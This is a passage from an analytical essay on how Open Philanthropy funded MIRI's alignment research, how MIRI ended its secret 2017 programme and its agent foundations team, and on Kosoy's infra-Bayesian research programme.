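Most reviewers considered the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016). The reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported this kind of self-checking to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. But nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself.

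*Asymptotic Convergence* fared worst. In it, Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor showed that when delays in feedback grow without limit, no method can be sure of keeping up with the best of a set of predictors. They therefore assumed that one predictor was already as good as possible, and gave an algorithm that eventually matches it. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, or a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in the published one. An adviser objected that the result depended mostly on the assumption, which took for granted that a predictor that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones.

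The estimates of difficulty were about right. In the comments on a 2016 MIRI fundraising post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI told a critic that the proof had taken less than a week.

Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* mostly questioned its usefulness. One outside reviewer pointed out that its algorithm is extremely slow, and suspected that someone who stops it early cannot know how far its current estimate is from the final one. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that a similar limit applies to logical induction. An adviser cared much more about whether a particular system behaves reasonably in the time it has than about how it would behave eventually. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a standard learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards.

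The advisers' discussion led Open Philanthropy to compare the five results to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The reviewers saw only a selection of MIRI's work, skewed towards recent hires, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds for an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015. Even Gregory Lewis, the critic Bensinger was answering, thought the comparison unfair because of that selection.

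The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Later developments support the advisers' judgment, as researchers have made little use of agent foundations mathematics in the large networks built since.

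### MIRI's prediction and its reply

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director at the time, published his answer in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He put the chance that outside reviewers would rate a paper "good" at 8% for *Asymptotic Convergence*, 10% for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, 20% for *Inductive Coherence* and 25% for *Optimal Predictors*. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, MIRI thought reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

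If that were exactly right, the review would have been worthless as evidence. A bad review is evidence against a research programme only to the extent that it is more likely when the programme has achieved little. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed if there has been real progress and a 95% chance if there hasn't. One unimpressed reviewer would then lower a 50% chance of progress only to 46%. Eight would lower it to 20% if they judged independently, but if the same unclear explanation confused them all, their reviews would be little more informative than one. A single enthusiastic reviewer would be much more informative than a single unimpressed one, raising a 50% chance to 80%.

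Someone who thought MIRI had achieved nothing would also have predicted poor reviews, so the fact that the prediction came true doesn't show which numbers are right. Lewis found it hard to believe that experts needed so much conversation with MIRI to appreciate its work, especially since some of the Open Philanthropy staff involved had worked with MIRI before.

The details also somewhat favour the reviewers. Soares expected most outsiders not to understand Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, but its outside reviewer explained it clearly and gave it the warmest of the published reviews. Soares also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, but a reviewer concluded that the proof as written did not establish the result. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Soares had given the advisers a 45%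 chance of rating *Inductive Coherence* as good progress on MIRI's own terms, and a 50% chance for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Because he thought either verdict was about equally likely, the advisers' opinions are more informative than Open Philanthropy's summary of the prediction suggests.

Soares had a better argument about what the reviewers should have judged. He regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result, because the interesting discovery was that the obvious methods for respecting logic conflicted with those for learning patterns. Attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. A reader of either paper alone could easily miss the conflict, though one adviser noticed it and thought it might be more interesting than anything else about *Inductive Coherence*. Open Philanthropy also left out a paper on how players in a game can learn to predict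 one another, the only result that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders.

In comments written before the reviews, Yudkowsky rejected technical difficulty as a measure of progress. He expected the ideas that would eventually make an AI safe to be simple at their core, so reviewers would think they could have found them themselves. Until then, he expected progress to consist mostly of stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they were open. His view has some support, since MIRI's concepts have spread further than its theorems. But it means a funder should look at whether other researchers take up the concepts, which can take much longer than 18 months to become clear.

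Soares thought his disagreement with the advisers about relevance was more about the future of AI than about the papers. He accepted that practical systems would almost certainly not be built on logic, and that by default nobody would have a principled understanding of how they reasoned. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning such systems, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first. Reviewing five papers could not settle either question. The rise of large trained networks has since counted heavily against his hope for basic research, but researchers still disagree about how hard it is to align systems that nobody fully understands.

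The review could show whether a proof was sound, roughly how hard it was to find and whether it duplicated earlier work. It could show much less reliably whether a modest paper would lead to better work. Its judgement of the research's relevance was a forecast about AI by four people who knew the field well.

### Why MIRI still got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. This would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The staff decided against it because of their reservations about the research, but they thought they could make a case for any amount from zero to the full grant. They settled on $500,000 for one year, more than a quarter of MIRI's 2016 budget.

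The staff's first reason for making a grant was that they might be wrong about the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge it, and Christiano, who had thought about such problems for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it. If the research was better than it looked, few other funders were likely to support it. The staff also expected a grant to bring more people into AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from more valuable work. They valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods, and they thought MIRI's new machine learning agenda might turn out better.

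Other reasons concerned what MIRI had already done rather than its future research. It had been writing in depth about the alignment problem since at least 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support in recognition of this. Its senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it should pay for part of that time. However, Open Philanthropy's staff worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that MIRI had little experience of machine learning.

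Only part of the grant therefore reflected Open Philanthropy's tolerance for failure. Some of it rewarded MIRI's past work, and MIRI would have deserved that reward even if agent foundations produced no useful results. Open Philanthropy was also wary of seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, so it chose a sum similar to what it expected to give well-funded academics.

It said there was a strong chance of renewal after a year, because its main questions would take longer to answer. About two years on, it expected to carry out a more thorough reassessment. To renew the grant at that point, it would probably need to see at least one of these:

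- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that agent foundations was relevant
- impressive results from the machine learning agenda
- some new benefit of another kind

This was a loose stopping condition. It gave an approximate date but named no particular result, and almost any achievement could count as a benefit of another kind. In 2015 Soares had set MIRI a more specific test, which was to develop a fully naturalised AIXI by 2020. He called this benchmark "very ambitious" in MIRI's fundraising post. AIXI is a model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and naturalising it would mean making the agent part of its world. MIRI had published no such theory by 2020. Missing so ambitious a target would not by itself have justified ending the grants, but a funder could at least have asked how far MIRI had got and why.

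### The renewals

Open Philanthropy made three more general support grants, each of them for longer than a year.

| Award | Amount | Term | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff decision after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff decision, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of committee members' votes |
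| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of committee members' votes |

These add up to $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, which brought MIRI's total to about $14.7 million.

#### One enthusiastic reviewer

The 2017 renewal came sooner than expected, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that the field generally regarded them as outstanding, that they were interested in AI safety, and that at least one of its close advisers rated them highly. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's research.

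Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its technical advisers' views, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can be enough to justify a grant for a funder that expects a few great successes to make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

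On the numbers used earlier, one enthusiastic reviewer is strong evidence of real progress, but only if the funder hasn't asked many others. If exactly one of five reviewers is enthusiastic, the probability of real progress rises from 50% to 67%. If exactly one of ten is, the probability falls to 46%, because more of them should have been enthusiastic if the progress were real. Open Philanthropy did not say how many comparable researchers it had consulted. In the review's favour, the reviewer judged logical induction itself, whereas the outsiders in 2016 had seen only the papers that led up to it.

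Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. The renewal led him to concede, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI.

The new grant raised annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding. It wanted other donors to share the cost and grantees to stay independent.

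This grant was the closest Open Philanthropy came to patient funding. Because of its length, a reassessment in 2018 would come too late to affect most of the grant.

#### Grants by committee

By 2019 a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers was setting the size of grants to MIRI and several other organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure. Members read and discussed material that the organisations submitted. Each member then proposed how to divide a set budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

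It chose averaging over a majority vote or consensus to leave room for individual judgment. A member who thought MIRI exceptionally promising could increase its grant without convincing the rest, which suits research that experts disagree about. The drawback is that nobody has to defend the final figure. A larger grant to MIRI also does not necessarily mean that anyone thought better of its research, because the committee divided a budget among several organisations, and that budget might have grown or the alternatives might have looked worse.

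Open Philanthropy said it was trying this because it found it hard to decide how much to give and felt that it wasn't providing as much oversight as it would like. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. In MIRI's case, donors who remembered the thorough review of 2016 could easily have assumed that it had investigated the later, much larger grants just as closely.

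The committee first awarded MIRI $2,112,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant (MIRI, 2019). Open Philanthropy added $540,000 in November 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains the decision in only a few sentences. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and the committee's combined judgment had determined the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large.

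Together with the rest of the 2019 money, the 2020 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. This exceeded Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to provide about $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with him and other funders replaced his share.

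Annual support had grown almost ninefold in four years, although Open Philanthropy said the arguments for and against it had barely changed since 2017. The grants were for general support, so they also paid for MIRI's private research.

### Whether MIRI met the conditions

The in-depth reassessment was due in about 2018, but Open Philanthropy appears never to have published one. It had also planned to add the details of its 2016 evaluation to the grant page, which still contains only the main conclusions. Dewey later said more in public about his own doubts, but the explanations for the 2019 and 2020 grants only refer back to earlier ones. The committee may have examined MIRI's research closely in private, but if so, other donors could not learn from its findings.

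The published record is only weak evidence that MIRI met the conditions. The enthusiastic review of logical induction strengthened the case that the research was good and had a chance of being very valuable, but Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of its advisers' opinions. The explanations for the renewals mention no results from the machine learning agenda and no other new benefits.

Such a benefit arguably existed. Duncan Sabien, an employee answering questions about a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. His opinion should be discounted somewhat because he worked there, but the spread of MIRI's concepts gives it some support. Open Philanthropy could have made this argument when it renewed the grants, and others could then have checked it.

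Open Philanthropy tolerated a lack of convincing results for longer than it had said it would. That might have been wise, since the 2016 review was weakest on the most important question, whether unimpressive early papers would lead to something valuable. But without a published reassessment, it is impossible to tell whether Open Philanthropy carefully decided to be patient or chose not to revisit a difficult question.

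### How the support ended

The 2020 grant was Open Philanthropy's last general support grant to MIRI, and its two-year term ended in 2022. In February of that year, Open Philanthropy closed the committee and gave the work to two of its teams. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the grants to MIRI stopped.

MIRI's account suggests that it may not have needed another grant. MIRI (2024) said it had not had to raise more money for some time because it had received major donations in 2020 and 2021 and was scaling back its alignment research. It still had about $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy applied its 2016 conditions and decided that MIRI had failed them.

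Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, returned as a donor in early 2026. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a $10 million gift from him, larger than any single grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy. By then MIRI worked mainly on public communication and policy, so the gift was not a judgment of its agent foundations research.

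## How MIRI ended two research programmes, in 2020 and 2024

MIRI's leaders gave up on two lines of alignment research while they still had money to continue them. In December 2020 they stopped putting their main effort into a programme they had begun in 2017 and kept mostly private. In June 2024 they closed the agent foundations team. MIRI's explanations don't suggest that a funder asked for either decision.

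### An alternative to gradient descent

Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong a network's answers are, adjusts each of the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained network can perform very well even though nobody decided how it should work. MIRI's leaders thought an advanced system built this way would be too opaque to align, so in 2017 they began looking for a different foundation.

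*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gives the fullest public account of this work, but few details. The most ambitious aim was to develop a new basic method of optimisation, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent by design. MIRI's staff also looked for ways to make parts of a system's thinking easy to inspect without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. They ran experiments on alignment problems they considered deeper than any that researchers had yet put into software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

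Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with ordinary machine learning, or even to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. He called the work "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. It was aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

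The new research appealed to MIRI's leaders partly because it could use more people. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could help build and test software. Benya Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the work about three years earlier, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would hold up. By November 2018, Soares wrote, none of them expected the research to fail soon.

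Bensinger (2018) shared the update on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. One reader there pointed out that any program that can recognise cats will be very complicated, whatever it is made of, but thought designers might still be able to divide the complexity into pieces small enough for a person to follow. MIRI may have had a good answer to this obvious doubt, but it had decided not to release the technical details.

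### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Under a policy that Soares announced in the same update, most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance whether an alignment insight would be safe to publish. It would be safe if it were like interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. But it could also be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing an insight of that kind might help someone build more powerful AI before anyone could control it.

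He also thought secrecy would make the research faster. Researchers had been holding back from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted they would get much from half-formed ideas.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get useful criticism from other scientists and to raise money from donors, who would see less of its work. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of most of these problems, but believed that the research would still go significantly faster overall.

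These costs had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It now seemed workable partly because MIRI was less constrained by money. This complicates the case for patient funding, because an organisation that depends less on impressing donors can take on stranger and slower problems, but it can also stop sharing its work, which makes it hard for even a patient funder to judge whether to keep waiting.

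Outsiders' first reactions were mostly sympathetic. One LessWrong commenter thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation concerned only with making progress. Another, who was planning a dissertation on related problems such as limiting an AI's side effects, worried about duplicating insights MIRI already had. A third pointed out that future recruits learn the subject by reading what MIRI publishes.

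### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI grew quickly because of the new research. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. According to MIRI (2019), it had added eight by December 2019, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20. Most recruits came through its free workshops for computer scientists, which lasted four and a half days. MIRI planned to hire around ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

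Spending rose even faster than staff numbers. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) put the year's total at $3.75 million, against an original projection of $2.8 million. The extra money went mainly on recruitment, interns and a new office. Over the next two years, spending doubled while the leaders' accounts of the new research became gloomier:

| Year | MIRI's total spending | What its leaders said about the new research |
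|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Steady and significant progress, but much slower than they would like |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Steady progress, but slower than expected and with disappointing results |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million | Largely failed |

In December 2019 Soares described steady progress as feeling less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues would notice that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into improving his own frameworks, but expected exciting results on core alignment problems "reasonably soon". He also pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

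Outsiders could learn little from this report, because researchers feel less and less confused whether they are slowly solving a problem or building an elegant theory that will turn out to be useless. They usually find out which they are doing by trying to prove or build something, and Soares acknowledged that there was not yet much of that to show. His prediction of results reasonably soon was more useful because outsiders could check whether it came true.

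A year later it had. MIRI announced in December 2020 that the research had "largely failed", by which Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell which of three things had gone wrong:

- MIRI might have carried out a good idea badly.
- The problem might simply have been too hard.
- The underlying theory might have been flawed.

The case for further funding depends on which of these it was. If MIRI handled a good idea badly, a better team might succeed with it, and a funder could reasonably pay that team to try. If the approach was sound but the problem was very hard, the work might need ten years instead of three. If the theory was wrong, further work on it would be wasted.

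When a good method can easily fail on the first attempt, one failure is only weak evidence against it. In the worked example based on Manso's model, good methods rarely failed, so a failure lowered the chance that the new method was good from 25% to about 4%. Suppose instead that a good method fails seven times in ten on a first attempt and a bad one always fails. One failure then lowers the chance only from 25% to about 19%, which by itself would hardly be a reason to stop.

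Soares's other reason was time. He thought alignment results would be useful only if they arrived before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, so it was better to abandon a project that was moving slowly enough for one that had a real chance of influencing how developers built the first such systems. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue the project left less time to look for a better one.

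Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved on to different experiments. A year earlier, MIRI had been planning to hire ten more people.

This is close to what Manso's model recommends. The researchers dropped a disappointing method, and their funder kept paying them. Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI earlier that year, for two years of general support, so MIRI's leaders could admit failure without losing the money. People with a grant tied to one project have a strong reason to keep reporting steady progress. Soares's blunt admission is probably one of the better arguments for general support.

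General support also made it hard to see what the failed programme had cost. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, and the new research was its largest focus. But that sum also paid for agent foundations, workshops, an office move and relocating staff during the pandemic, and MIRI doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by programme.

### Why MIRI closed the agent foundations team

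Agent foundations lasted more than three years longer than the newer programme. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders looked for better plans, discussed AI risk with other researchers and wrote up their general views. They kept the agent foundations team at the same size but did not try to expand it. MIRI's annual spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI changed direction in 2023. Malo Bourgon (2024) explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a few months after becoming chief executive. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it would probably prioritise policy and public communication over research.

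Bourgon wrote that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan that he knew of.

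Soares and Yudkowsky had a broader reason. They believed that humanity shouldn't try to solve alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. On this view, a few more good theorems would be little reason to keep the team.

Bourgon's post included a dissent from the new priorities by a colleague he called Lisa, presumably Lisa Thiergart, whom he thanked for helping with the post. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought its greater strength in the medium to long term was research. She wanted more experimental staff and more technical work that regulators could use, for example on safety standards, and thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for this work. Over the next one to three years, she expected persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus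 to achieve more than regulation.

A reader of the update objected to its pessimism about the whole field. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before Einstein did without it, so a stuck field may only need different concepts. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from MIRI's failures that alignment is hopeless. It is a weaker argument for MIRI keeping its own team, which shared many of the assumptions the reader wanted newcomers to avoid.

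MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* announced the closure on 14 June. Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding and only a legal and administrative home at MIRI. They decided against both, without saying why, and praised the team for "some stellar work".

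One LessWrong reader found this puzzling, reasoning that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time for something, so an organisation campaigning for a pause ought to want alignment research to continue. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular. The staff member still thought it was good that this research existed.

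The deadline was part of MIRI's reasoning both times, but the decisions had different grounds. In 2020 its leaders were disappointed with the 2017 programme and wanted to find a better way to do alignment research, which counts somewhat against that programme. By 2024 they doubted that any alignment research would be ready in time, and agent foundations was not among the few kinds they still wanted to support. Someone who expects AGI to take much longer could agree with everything MIRI wrote about the agent foundations team and still want to fund it, so the 2024 closure is weak evidence that the research had failed.

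A lack of money was not the reason either, given MIRI's reserves. Late that year, MIRI (2024) again blamed slow progress for its change of strategy, writing that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### What the closure was like for Abram Demski

Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, was on the team and described its closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). When he wrote it that August, he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the process that led to the decision, and after that on applying for grants and jobs. He had not yet found funding, and was mostly taking a break from worrying about it to get back to research.

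People inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same work, so he planned to. His main question was still when one intelligent system can trust another. To pay for the work, he opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular donations. He preferred to get money directly from people who valued his work than to keep justifying it in grant applications.

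Demski's highest tier at first was $50 a month, and one commenter warned that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make a salary. Another suggested a tier of $10,000 a month, equal to 200 supporters at $50, for someone who wanted to pay for a full-time researcher. When Demski added a $500 tier, somebody promptly signed up.

A LessWrong commenter who was helping the team to organise had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the researchers that they would be better off somewhere that believed in their work, with their own budget and agenda. The team had not agreed on a leader or a shared plan, so by then the most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

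Even a well-founded decision to stop can therefore waste a lot of research time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute reduces this problem by giving scientists money to wind down when it ends their appointments. MIRI made its announcement about two weeks before the team left, although Demski, at least, had known for months that a decision was coming.

Demski also disagreed with Soares's 2018 prediction that secrecy would speed up research. His impression was that it slowed research down significantly, because private work gets less feedback. He felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive work and found it hard to see how it could do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough idea, but he never knew what. Soares and Demski were both judging from their own experience, and no comparison could settle the matter. But Demski's doubts are hard to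 dismiss, because the private programme had produced very little that its leaders wanted to build on.

### What outsiders could judge

Secrecy had begun to put off smaller donors well before the 2017 programme ended. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that the fundraiser had raised $601,120 of its $1 million goal, down from $947,000 in 2018. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with its publication policy or couldn't compare it with other charities because it published so little. MIRI also listed lower cryptocurrency prices, tax changes and fewer opportunities for matched donations as possible causes, but didn't know how much each factor mattered. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was increasing its support. Someone giving a few hundred dollars mostly has to rely on public information, without the private briefings that a funder of that size can ask for.

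The policy also ended a useful experiment in forecasting. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI's published research would show in each of five areas in 2018, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. When he scored the results, three areas had fallen short of his predictions and two had matched them. MIRI cautioned that the scores didn't measure its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private than he expected. It made no predictions for 2019, since it couldn't predict what it would disclose.

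The same problem came up during MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. A commenter on the EA Forum asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the last several years. Sabien, the MIRI employee who answered, thought people overestimated how much of MIRI's reticence came from fear of dangerous ideas. Sabien said the main reason was that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things that each had a small chance of working, without having to justify every one. Sabien added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI.

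The commenter was not satisfied, and pointed out that other organisations with varied projects still account for them. The commenter asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes and how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time. The commenter also asked how MIRI had divided its money between projects, and what its record showed about its ability to carry out new ones. Any donor might want to ask these questions about research that is likely to fail.

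Speaking for himself, Sabien praised agent foundations and called a later research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. He dated this push to 2020 and 2021, which doesn't quite match the 2017 programme, but he described an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea, which suggests that he meant the programme's last phase. On money, he could say only that MIRI tended to ask whether something was worth doing and then find the resources.

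Outsiders can check his opinion of agent foundations by reading the papers and seeing who has used the ideas, but they have to take his word on the other programme. A bet can be right even if it fails. To judge whether this one was right, a donor would need to know roughly how likely MIRI thought it was to succeed, what it cost and what success would have been worth. Sabien said that MIRI's estimates of its chances had been pretty well calibrated, meaning that projects succeeded about as often as it predicted. Garrabrant's scores don't support that claim, although they measured amounts of progress rather than probabilities and covered only published work.

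The 2017 programme did produce trained people, a result that outsiders could see. Of those who attended its 2018 workshops for computer scientists, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns there and several joined other safety organisations. MIRI paid for these workshops partly to staff its private research, so their alumni are an indirect return on a programme that otherwise left little for others to use.

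When MIRI announced the closure of the agent foundations team, one of the first commenters on LessWrong asked for a post-mortem. MIRI doesn't seem to have published a detailed one for either programme. It would be especially valuable for the 2017 research, because an account of what the researchers tried and where they got stuck might help someone else work out whether the theory was flawed or just poorly executed. MIRI originally kept the work private partly because it might help people build more powerful AI. That concern is weaker now that the researchers have largely given up on the approach, but it still matters if the theory was sound.

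## Theorists working on small grants: infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions

Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth have each spent years leading a programme of mathematical research similar to that of MIRI's agent foundations team. Each has worked alone or with one or two collaborators, mostly on small grants. They published far more of their work than MIRI did after 2017, but few people had the mathematical knowledge or the time to judge it, and the grantmakers who funded it relied heavily on other people's opinions.

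### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She wants a theory of agents good enough to prove, under clear assumptions, that a method of aligning an AI will work. She starts from learning theory, which studies how well an algorithm can perform after a given amount of experience.

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and shifts towards the ones that predict best. The usual guarantees in learning theory assume that one of these hypotheses is exactly true. That assumption is nearly always false, because an agent embedded in its world cannot hold an exact model of it.

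In 2020 Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. For example, it might specify that every second digit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other digits open. The agent uses the set of all probability distributions that fit the hypothesis, rather than a single distribution. It then picks the action whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

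Suppose a market stall can stock umbrellas, which earn $100 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one, or sunglasses, which earn $90 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. It can also stock half of each. The owner knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 70%.

| Stock | Expected earnings at 20% rain | At 45% | At 70% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $20 | $45 | $70 | $20 |
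| Sunglasses | $72 | $49.50 | $27 | $27 |
| Half of each | $46 | $47.25 | $48.50 | $46 |

An owner who settles on the middle figure of 45% will stock sunglasses, and will average only $27 a day if the true chance of rain is 70%. An infra-Bayesian owner stocks half of each and expects at least $46. That minimum holds even if the chance of rain changes daily in a pattern the owner could never model, as long as it stays within the range. In a dry climate, though, this owner earns less than the $72 that sunglasses would have averaged. The rule also gives no guidance if the set of distributions is so wide that every action has a terrible worst case.

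Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler analysed this rule for single decisions in 1989. Kosoy and Appel wanted agents that learn, and for those agents the obvious way of updating on evidence goes wrong. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. You win $100 if it is yellow, and if it isn't, you win $100 for correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Planning to guess black wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, so it is worth $66.67. Planning to guess red might win on only 30, so under this rule it is worth $33.33.

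You therefore plan to guess black. Then you learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you simply discard the yellow balls, the worst case for black is now zero, because there may be no black balls. The worst case for red is still $33.33, so you would abandon your plan even though nothing unexpected had happened.

Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids this by remembering, for each distribution, what it would have earned in the outcomes the evidence ruled out. If there are no black balls, 60 are yellow, and the plan would have won on all of those. When the agent counts these winnings, guessing black is still worth $66.67 under every mix, so it keeps to its plan.

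An agent that keeps track of situations it isn't in can also cope better with predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. MIRI was mainly interested in this breadth, and its staff thought the framework might help with decision theory, agents embedded in their environment, and combining probability with logical deduction.

The strongest results so far are about learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options while an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from a set the learner doesn't know. She compared the learner's average reward with the best that someone who knew the sets could guarantee, and for some kinds of hypothesis she gave an algorithm whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). They improved on the best known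 bounds in two special cases but did not address how much computation a learner would need.

Learning theorists outside alignment can check these theorems and compare them with their own. The route from the theorems to a safe AI is much less developed. Kosoy's candidate method, Physicalist Superimitation, would have an AI model the physical world, including itself and its user, and work out from that model what the user values. The method builds on a 2021 extension of infra-Bayesianism that had a strange limitation, which Kosoy acknowledged. The agent could never prefer that a computation not run, so it could not count any simulated experience as worse than no experience.

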